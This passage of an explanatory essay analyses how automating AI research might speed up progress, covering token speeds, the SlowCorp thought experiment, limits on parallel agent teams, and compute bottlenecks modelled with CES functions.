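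A model's speed also depends on the length of its input. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed recorded sessions of coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. Codex's median generation speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000. An AI researcher that keeps a long project history in its input may therefore run noticeably slower than one answering a short question.

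Specialised chips are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second. In a Cerebras blog post, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) claims that the service is five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. OpenAI did not give a price when it announced the service. By the formula above, with λ at 0.4, a fourteenfold speed-up would be worth buying at up to about 52 times the standard price per token, provided everything else in the research process kept pace.

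An agent's overall speed usually won't increase as much as its writing speed. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* points out that both of OpenAI's figures are maximums, and that users also wait for the model to process their input and for outside tools to respond. An agent that spends half its time waiting for programs to run can't double its speed by writing faster.

Tokens per second do not translate directly into serial speed relative to a human. According to Epoch AI, people used to consider a model fast enough if it matched human reading speed, or about 10 tokens per second. A model that writes 750 tokens per second is 75 times as fast as that. But if it needed ten times as many tokens as an expert to reach a judgement, it would be only 7.5 times as fast as the expert. Nobody knows what that token ratio is for research.

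### Three imaginary companies

It is hard to picture what researchers who think fifty times as fast would achieve, but it may be easier to picture the effect of slowing researchers down. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies. The guesses in it are those of Ryan Greenblatt, the main author.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
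|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier AI company | Similar to a frontier AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

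The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. The number of chips varies so that each company has the same total compute for experiments, no matter how long its staff have to use it.

NormalCorp represents a frontier AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who work fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt's factor of fifty combines faster thinking with a factor of three for working around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination and for passing easy tasks to weaker models.

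Greenblatt first asks how long NormalCorp would need to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth as many staff, none of them above the median. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, which makes it at least ten times as productive.

Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies the available time by fifty and improves the staff, and it increases headcount by a larger factor than going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp did. Greenblatt argues that if losing speed, numbers and quality cuts progress by a factor of ten, gaining them should raise it by at least about ten. His best guess is about twenty. By the same argument, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

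Greenblatt's guess of twentyfold faster progress is much lower than the idea production function would give if everything sped up together. Even with λ as low as 0.3, having fifty times as many researchers, each working fifty times as fast, would multiply progress by about 160, before counting quality. His guess therefore already makes a large allowance for the fixed supply of compute. AutomatedCorp has one H100 per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. However, he assumes that better algorithms will by then have greatly reduced the compute that experiments need, so that a hundred chips could train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week.

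AutomatedCorp has also chosen faster researchers over more copies. By Greenblatt's figures, the compute that runs its 200,000 fast researchers could run about 10 million at human speed. At λ = 0.4, the fast researchers make around ten times as much progress as the 10 million would, ignoring the savings from running models slowly.

### Whether gaining speed mirrors losing it

The argument holds only if slowing researchers down and speeding them up by the same factor would change progress by similar factors. There are several reasons to doubt this.

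The parallel penalty may get worse as a company grows, so the move from 4,000 people to 200,000 could add less than its size suggests. Greenblatt allowed for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while multiplying AutomatedCorp's by fifty. The two steps are about equal if λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people but only 0.3 above that, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. Commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a thousand research groups might just find the same 20 insights fifty times over, and preferred a tenfold speed-up to a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that, even with λ at 0.4, the extra workers are worth only a fivefold speed-up, compared with fiftyfold from speed itself. This is a good answer, because if most of the gain comes from speed, even a hard limit on parallel work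 would leave most of it intact.

Comparing a week with a year is more problematic because people need days to get started on a project, so a year may be worth far more than 52 separate weeks. SlowCorp would then look hopeless for reasons mostly unrelated to slow thinking. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. He adds that 50 uninterrupted years might similarly be worth more than 50 times one year, but concedes that the problem is probably worse for the week.

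Another reader extended this objection to the whole field. AI researchers have developed their methods around the staff and chips they have. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per person and no established way to use them, and a normal large training run wouldn't finish within its week. A field that had always had slow researchers and abundant chips would have automated much more of its experimentation and designed training runs to finish in a day. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore the length of training runs, but SlowCorp would still lack the methods. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had always worked under its own constraints, which would do better than the one in the table. As the reader said, it is very hard to guess how much better. AutomatedCorp would have little of this problem, because its staff would have decades to adapt. So a tenfold gap may overstate the effect of slow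 thinking and be a poor guide to the gain from fast thinking.

The comparison is also asymmetric in researcher quality. SlowCorp loses all of its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp has many more researchers at that level than NormalCorp but none better. If a few exceptional people produce most of the progress, losing them slows research more than adding others like them speeds it up. Greenblatt replies that one could restore the symmetry by making everyone at SlowCorp worse, and everyone at AutomatedCorp better, by the gap between a median researcher and the best. The best AI researchers would then be far better than any human. But he thinks early automation is more likely to produce many researchers at the level of the best humans. That case is still asymmetric, so the objection mostly holds for quality.

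The most serious possibility is that human researchers already make nearly full use of the available compute. Slowing them down could then greatly reduce progress, even though speeding them up would add little. Suppose that at NormalCorp each step of progress takes 20% of its time in human work and 80% in waiting for chips. If people worked fifty times more slowly, each step would take 10.8 times as long (0.2 × 50 + 0.8). If they worked fifty times faster, each step would take 0.804 times as long (0.2 / 50 + 0.8), so progress would be only 24% faster.

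Greenblatt considers a version of this in which companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. He compares it to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI research is so finely balanced. Its compute grew more than 10-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025, and progress didn't depend on keeping the ratio of labour to compute within a narrow range. AI companies also can't pay for much faster people, so there is no reason to think they have reached the ideal thinking speed. A reader replied that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the largest scale, which did not grow with total compute.

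In a more general reply, Greenblatt imagines an alien civilisation with our chips, whose AI researchers think fifty times more slowly than ours and are only as good as our median. Its members could look at the three companies and wrongly worry that their own labour was already close to its limit. For them, the jump to AutomatedCorp is roughly the same as our jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. He argues that we should expect similar gains unless we have a specific reason to think our position is different from theirs.

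This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI research works, but it is weak evidence against someone who does. In the example with 20% human work, the aliens would spend about 93% of their time on labour, and they could probably find that out. Greenblatt accepts that experiments could settle the matter, but he doubts that studying how AI research works today could settle it alone. His doubt is reasonable because chips running badly chosen experiments look just as busy as chips running good ones.

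### Thinking longer about the same experiment

One reader of Greenblatt's argument described an automated workforce as more researchers who can each think longer between experiments, and tentatively thought the returns to this extra thinking were "quite harsh". A chemist who waits a week for a result can spend the first day checking the design and planning the next test. By the fourth day, she is probably guessing about things the result will show anyway.

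If the number of experiments is fixed, a large advantage in thinking speed can produce a much smaller gain in the value of the research. Suppose the value of each experiment is proportional to thinking time raised to the power 0.2. Fifty times as much thinking would then make each experiment only about 2.2 times as valuable. The power would have to be about 0.59 for speed alone to produce a tenfold gain. Nobody has measured this power for AI research, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

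Fast researchers have better options than thinking harder about the same plan. They can write more efficient code, notice a failing run early and stop it, or replace one large experiment with several small ones. Greenblatt's twentyfold guess assumes researchers who are better as well as faster. He agrees that extra thinking must eventually stop adding value, once somebody has done all the useful theory and picked the best possible experiments, but he claims we have no particular reason to think we are close to that point.

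How soon the returns to faster thinking diminish depends heavily on how long experiments take. If a researcher thinks for eight hours about a test that runs for one, thinking fifty times faster makes each round almost eight times as quick. If the test runs for a week, the same speedup saves less than 5% of the time. Fast AI researchers would therefore have a strong incentive to learn as much as possible from short, small experiments, and their gains would depend on whether the results held for the largest models.

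## Coordination and the limits of parallel research

Thinking faster beats adding researchers only because λ, the parallel exponent, is below 1. Most models treat λ as a constant, but it represents the combined effect of several problems. Researchers repeat each other's work, they spend time keeping each other informed, and some steps can't begin until others end. These problems grow with headcount in different ways, so a single constant can describe them only over a limited range at best.

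### What λ combines

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising projects, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Ten researchers cover about 9.6 different projects, a hundred cover 63, and a thousand cover practically all of them. Going from ten researchers to a hundred multiplies useful work by 6.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. Going from a hundred to a thousand multiplies it by only 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. If someone assigns the projects, a hundred researchers can cover all 100. Either way, once every project is covered, extra researchers add nothing until someone thinks of more projects.

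Communication can take so much time that adding researchers reduces a team's total output. If each researcher has to spend 1% of the working week keeping up with each colleague, a team of 50 loses about half its time and does the work of about 25 uninterrupted people, and a team of 100 does the work of one. No λ above zero can represent this, because the equation then always gives more progress for more researchers. In real teams, researchers cope by talking to fewer colleagues, which brings back some of the duplication.

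Steps that must be done in order also limit how much adding researchers can speed up a project. If a fifth of the work must be done in order and the rest can be divided freely, no number of researchers can finish the project more than five times as fast as one researcher could.

Forecasters nevertheless tend to take λ from human research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explicitly makes the assumption this requires. It combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity of research effort, which acts on existing algorithms in the same way regardless of its source. Forecasters can then use historical data on human researchers to calibrate their predictions about AI.

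Estimates of λ from human researchers may not apply to AI researchers. They reflect rival laboratories, slow reading and years of training, and copies of an AI system share few of these constraints. They also come from a narrow range of headcounts. The research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold over four decades, whereas a developer could expand its AI workforce by a much larger factor almost overnight.

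### A ceiling on useful effort

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, objects to any constant λ. He argues that a constant λ means that, with enough researchers, technology can advance arbitrarily quickly at any moment.

He asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers work on it with today's tools, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. But under the standard equation, if the existing engineers need a year to double productivity and λ is 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. This hardly matters with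 human engineers, because nobody can hire that many, but it matters more if each improvement in software adds to the number of researchers.

Trammell therefore proposes that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer: raw research input, or the parallelization technology needed to divide the work, carry it out, coordinate it and put it back together. Writing P for the number of researchers whom that technology can keep usefully busy, one simple version is

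growth rate of A = θ × min(N, P)^λ / A^β

where min means the smaller of the two. P can rise. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, for example, and Trammell also counts Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents on one project.

AI research has this problem too, because no developer could run every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion parameters, even at one bit each, has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Some computations in a training run also have to wait for others, and faster chips can shorten that wait but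 more chips can't.

### Three cases

Growth after automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, the conventional result holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

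The simple loop, in which headcount rises in proportion to A, can be used to quantify these cases. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, so r is 1.67 and growth would accelerate without a ceiling on headcount. Let P rise in proportion to A^p. Once headcount reaches the ceiling, each doubling of A has the following effects.

| p | Rise in the ceiling | Change in the growth rate of A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
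| 1 | 100% | +15% | Conventional acceleration |
| 0.8 | 74% | +7% | Slower acceleration |
| 0.6 | 52% | None | Exponential growth |
| 0.3 | 23% | −10% | Stall |

Growth accelerates if p is above β/λ, which equals 1/r, and stalls if p is below it. Headcount grows exactly as fast as A in this loop, so P cannot outpace A while lagging behind headcount, and the middle case has to begin at 1/r instead. A technology with better returns to research can therefore avoid a stall with slower progress in coordination. At r = 3, P would need to rise only as the cube root of A to keep growth from slowing. Even when growth still explodes, the delay can be considerable. From the same starting growth rate, the loop with p = 0.8 takes twice as long to run away as the loop with p = 1.

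A ceiling might also be too far off to matter. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. If that jump left the ceiling, P, at 100 times the initial headcount, and p were 0.6, headcount would reach the ceiling only after software had become 100,000 times better. Software could well reach physical limits on its efficiency before then. If coordination tools never improved, headcount would reach the ceiling once software had become 100 times better. But automation also multiplies headcount on the first day, and nobody knows whether the new workforce would start above or below the ceiling.

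Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of parallelization technology has, so historical data contain little evidence about the ceiling on parallel research. Past growth can still rule out an explosion in his model, as in the conventional one, if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the conventional model predicts an explosion, while his allows either outcome.

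Taking the smaller of N and P assumes that researchers above the ceiling add nothing. In practice they would probably contribute a little, and they could also work on better coordination tools. Trammell answers that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem with the same constraints. That is fair, but it doesn't determine p, which might be high if coordination software is easy to improve.

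The ceiling also slows progress less if λ is low. At λ = 0.3, a millionfold increase in headcount speeds up progress 63-fold. If researchers beyond a 10,000-fold increase added nothing, the speedup would be 16-fold, about four times smaller, even though 99% of the researchers would be contributing nothing.

Even if adding more researchers eventually stops helping, improving their quality and serial speed could still help. Trammell lists rising intelligence, including better research taste, as a separate way for automation to accelerate research.

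### What copies share

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can begin with the same weights and context as the others on a project, so it can start with everything they have learned. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and machine-readable results without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found competitors either, and according to Trammell, their staying would greatly help technological development in some growth models.

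The last advantage holds only inside one company. If three developers each run a million copies and keep their results secret, they may well each make many of the same discoveries. People sometimes leave to start a company because their employer won't pursue their idea, so a workforce that never leaves could pursue a less varied set of ideas.

The main weakness of copies is their lack of variety. Trammell imagines that every instance of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is as smart as Einstein in every sense. Their biases would still be highly correlated, and he thinks one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins.

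Running many copies of an AI researcher can add much less than their number suggests, because their ideas are correlated. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the field uses only the best one, and 80% of the variance comes from biases that all the copies share. The best idea from 100 copies is then about as good as the best from five independent researchers of the same ability, and 10,000 copies match about 15. The 80% figure is invented, but the example shows that counting copies as separate people could greatly overstate their contribution.

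Today's AI instances are much less diverse than an equally large human team, but Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are more malleable than brains. Developers can already give copies of a model different instructions and materials, but it is less clear that this makes the copies think differently, rather than think the same way with different information.

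Good coordination can also eliminate the variety of approaches. If all the copies read the same log, they may all drop their own approaches for whichever one is ahead at the time.

### Experiments with more agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research system from Meta on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU), and all drew on a shared pool of earlier solutions. The scores below are average percentile ranks against the human competitors.

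| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents did far better than one, but eight did only about as well as four. Each score has a standard error of more than three points, so the last four agents could have produced a modest gain that the results don't show. The formula that best fits the results rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each doubling adds a similar amount before a further adjustment that keeps scores below 100. With a fixed λ, each doubling would instead multiply progress by a constant factor.

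Larger groups of agents also show diminishing returns. *Agensh* (2026) describes groups of agents that had six hours to reproduce existing software. For pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 passed 55%. The first 127 extra agents added 17 percentage points and the next 896 added four.

Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30% of the pandoc tests, 32 took an hour, and 128 took half an hour. Comparing times to the same pass rate is a good way to estimate λ, because every group has faced the same difficulty. With 16 times as many agents, the work went three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. But the times come from checkpoints half an hour apart, so the true value could be quite different. Reproducing an existing program is also very different from research.

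### Sharing too little and sharing too much

In *AIRA2*, eight agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's solutions. They improved quickly for a few hours, then levelled off at about the performance a single agent reached more slowly.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, including writing fast GPU code and formalising a mathematical proof. The agents all used the same fairly small model and worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best solution. When the agents worked independently, the first 20 produced 60 to 94% of the gain from 100, depending on the task.

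Wang and colleagues let agents in a team read and post on a shared forum. On one task, a team of ten scored 79 on average, compared with 69 for the best of ten independent agents, so the agents gained something from each other beyond having ten attempts. But a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30%.

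The forum posts suggest a reason for the decline in large teams. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but in a large one it leaves dozens of agents refining the same solution. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs at each size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, which may account for some of the decline.

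If a better forum would have helped, the decline reflects the parallelization technology of 2026 and could change. Other results also suggest that organisation matters. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares agents that share their experience and have specialised roles with agents that only share and agents that do neither. On GPU code and similar tasks, the specialised agents' programs took 1.3 to 33.9% less time to run than those of agents that only shared, and 1.9 to 27.5% less than those of agents that shared nothing. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles did worse than not sharing.

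When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks they compared. The workers could communicate only through the manager and often had to wait.

Training can make the same organisation work better. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, which all share the same weights and communicate through a message board. The organisation outscored a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Two other models each scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when organised the same way. Teamwork therefore seems to be partly a skill of the agents, so P could rise as the models improve, as well as when the tools around them do.

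Most of the organisation's gain came from more thinking. A single agent given as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain, but by the authors' calculation it took about three times as long. If a benchmark question could be treated as a research programme, nine agents working three times as fast as one would correspond to a λ of 0.5.

Much larger groups already exist. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a developer can run a group of that size and get results from it, but not whether 1,000 agents would have taken much longer.

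### Why none of this isolates λ

Some experiments add equipment along with researchers. Each extra agent comes with another GPU in *AIRA2*, and with another robot in *ENPIRE* (2026), where agents improve the control software of physical robots. Larger groups of agent-robot pairs found a successful method much sooner, but that speedup reflects the extra robots as well as the extra agents.

Current agents also make less progress the longer they run, which makes parallel work look better than it otherwise would. The idea production function implies that one researcher working for eight days should achieve at least as much as eight researchers working for one day. But in *AIRA2*, eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9 and one agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8, with the same total GPU time. Wang and colleagues found on one task that an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to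 52.7 between the sixth hour and the twelfth, and that two agents working together for six hours did better than one working for twelve. When a lone agent gets stuck, a second one looks valuable even if it adds few ideas. Parallel work would look worse by comparison if agents could keep making progress for weeks.

A fixed deadline also makes it hard to tell λ and β apart, because larger groups get further and run into harder ideas. If 1,000 agents end up with only slightly better results than 100, the extra 900 may have duplicated work (a low λ), or the remaining improvements may have been very hard to find (a high β).

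Trammell raises this problem himself and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research task, such as improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training small language models. Experimenters would measure progress over a fixed period, find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and see how far that point moves when the agents have better coordination tools.

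Recording when each group passes each milestone would make the test more informative. If λ is constant at 0.5, four times the agents should reach every milestone, easy or hard, in half the time. If the advantage disappears between 1,000 and 4,000 agents, there is a ceiling. Repeating the test with better tools would show how fast the ceiling rises, which is how Trammell's three cases differ.

The closest existing result suggests that adding many researchers brings limited gains, though it comes from a very small test. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four agents working in parallel with one. The four raised the average best score by 21% on a programming-contest problem, but brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, which involves training a small language model. Letting agents communicate didn't stop progress from levelling off on any task. The paper's remedy is to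 make them periodically forget their earlier work and start again.

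## How experiments and compute limit better researchers

However well AI researchers coordinate, they still have to test their ideas, usually by training a model, and a developer with a fixed number of chips can run only so many tests. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that if thinking became abundant, the time experiments take to run would hold progress back. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra thinking wouldn't bring an enormous speedup.

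### Thinking and compute as separate inputs

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Write E for the compute available for experiments and L for the total amount of thinking, which rises with both headcount and serial speed. Research effort F is then

F = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and it replaces headcount in the idea production function:

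growth rate of A = θ × F^λ / A^β

The weight w reflects how much compute matters, and ρ (rho) reflects how easily thinking can replace it. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but not if σ is below 1. At σ = 1, the function becomes E^w × L^(1 − w), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

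Suppose E and L both equal 1 today and E stays there. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, and F approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates this ceiling for w = 0.5. One value of ρ he uses, −0.4, comes from Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate for American manufacturing. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so research effort would stay below six times today's level however many AI researchers a developer ran and however fast they thought.

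| Increase in thinking | F at ρ = −1 | F at ρ = −0.4 | F at ρ = −0.2 | F at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson treats F as the pace of progress, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. If λ were 0.5, a ceiling of 5.7 on effort would limit the pace of progress to 2.4.

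The simple loop would stop accelerating well before it reached the ceiling. Thinking's share is the percentage by which effort rises when thinking rises by 1%. It starts at 0.5 in this example and falls as thinking becomes abundant. Growth accelerates only while r multiplied by this share is above 1. If r is 3 and ρ is −0.4, the acceleration ends once thinking has increased 5.7-fold. Epoch had claimed that the loop would fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency, and Davidson wasn't sure where the claim came from. This calculation also gives a limit of less than tenfold for any r below about 3.5.

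Davidson describes the ceiling mainly to argue that it is too low. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. But those estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to measure effects within a year or so. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines can reorganise if it has longer, and long-run data fit ρ = 0 quite well. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

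He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant thinking could let AI researchers run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. Smaller experiments have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. This is his judgement after talking to AI researchers. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range compute wouldn't matter much early on. But in the table, a thousand times as much thinking already produces only a third as much effort at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0.

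### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI companies directly. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee when pay rises relative to the price of compute, and the strength of its response reveals σ:

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by quadrupling compute per employee, σ is 2. If it keeps compute per employee the same, σ is 0.

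Whitfill and Wu's data contain 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook and compute prices from the rental rates of chips. Pay came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on compute for research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

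The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if the two were good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are tests at close to the scale of the company's largest models. They measured this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

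The result reverses because raw compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, for example, an experiment at a tenth of the frontier scale costs a hundred times as much as before. Companies bought more raw compute as its price fell, but they also spent a growing share of their budgets on near-frontier experiments as the price of those rose, which is what buyers do when they have no good substitute.

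The estimate near zero is weaker than its standard error suggests. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Because that number cannot respond to price, experiments will look as if they have no substitute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a figure for OpenAI in 2024 that puts 90% of research and development compute in experiments and 10% in final training runs. That ratio of nine to one is 27 times the one in the data. The definitions may differ, and a wrong ratio would not affect the estimate if it were constant, but such a large disagreement about one company in one year gives reason to doubt that anyone knows the trend.

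The higher estimate also has problems. It falls to 0.89, below the threshold, when compute prices are calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it reduced σ to about zero.

### Returns after allowing for compute

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the condition for acceleration becomes much stricter. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the loop then accelerates only if r × (1 − w) is above 1, because better software multiplies thinking but does not increase experiment compute.

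In the Cobb-Douglas case, a company that gets the most research from its budget spends a fraction w of it on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, which puts w at about two-thirds. Allowing for compute therefore cuts the returns to research by a factor of about three.

Dividing r by three is enough to change the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates of r, including central values of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. After the cut, these fall to 0.63 and 0.42. Both are below 1, so the loop would stall on either estimate. Only the top of the range for language models, 3.21, stays above 1 after the cut, at 1.07.

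The cut in r assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson thinks it does, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with A, and the full r applies again. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms make the frontier run and the experiment more powerful by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Whether r is 1.89 or 0.63 therefore depends on how much a developer can learn from models far smaller than its best.

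### Whether past progress shows a ceiling

The growth of compute since AlexNet in 2012 is also an argument against low values of ρ. One commenter on Davidson's article estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown by only three or four. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck during that time.

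The formula supports this. Suppose thinking and compute matter equally today and ρ is −0.4. In 2012, compute was roughly 30,000 times scarcer relative to thinking, so thinking's share of research effort would have been less than 2%, and 10% more thinking would have sped up progress by less than 0.2%. Few people who remember the field in 2012 would accept that better researchers mattered so little. The commenter added that companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share has plainly grown.

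Davidson called this pretty compelling and raised his estimate of ρ. Another commenter was less convinced, because the price of compute relative to labour had also changed by orders of magnitude. The ratio of compute to labour would then have changed a great deal unless they were perfect complements, so the size of the change alone is weak evidence about ρ.

The argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which Davidson defines as runs that use 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. If a company's total compute and the compute for its frontier training runs both grow a hundredfold, it can run only as many of these experiments as before. He guesses that the number has shrunk a little over the past decade, while the labour supply, adjusted for duplicated work and falling quality, has grown perhaps tenfold. With ρ at −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour would lower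 its share from 50% to 28%. Compute would have become more of a constraint without making researchers useless, which he considers roughly realistic.

But his article also contains a good objection to this. If near-frontier experiments were essential and the world could afford fewer and fewer of them, algorithmic progress should have slowed down over the decade, and he doesn't think it did. A commenter answered that each company might have kept its own number steady. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. If so, near-frontier experiments became scarcer only for academics and small firms.

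It's also not obvious why the relevant scale should keep rising. A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asked why "frontier scale" should change over time when what matters is progress towards some milestone, such as automating AI research. The best answer is that some improvements work on small models but fail on large ones, so a company building larger models has to check them at a larger size. Developers could measure how often this happens by testing a random sample of small-scale improvements at full scale.

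### How judgement saves experiments

More copies and faster copies both add to L, so they face the same limit, which better researchers may avoid by choosing better experiments. If a developer has compute for 100 experiments a month and 2% of the ideas its researchers pick work, it gets two successes a month. If 6% worked, it would get six with the same compute. Doubling the number of researchers without improving their judgement would still produce two, and more ideas would wait to be tested.

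This is quality outside the exponent, so it multiplies the whole result:

growth rate of A = θ × q × F^λ / A^β

When λ is 1, ρ is −0.4 and thinking is unlimited, progress reaches at most 5.7 times its present rate if q is 1, and 23 times if q is 4. Better judgement raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it. A success rate of 2% can improve at most 50-fold, and any further gain would require each success to be worth more.

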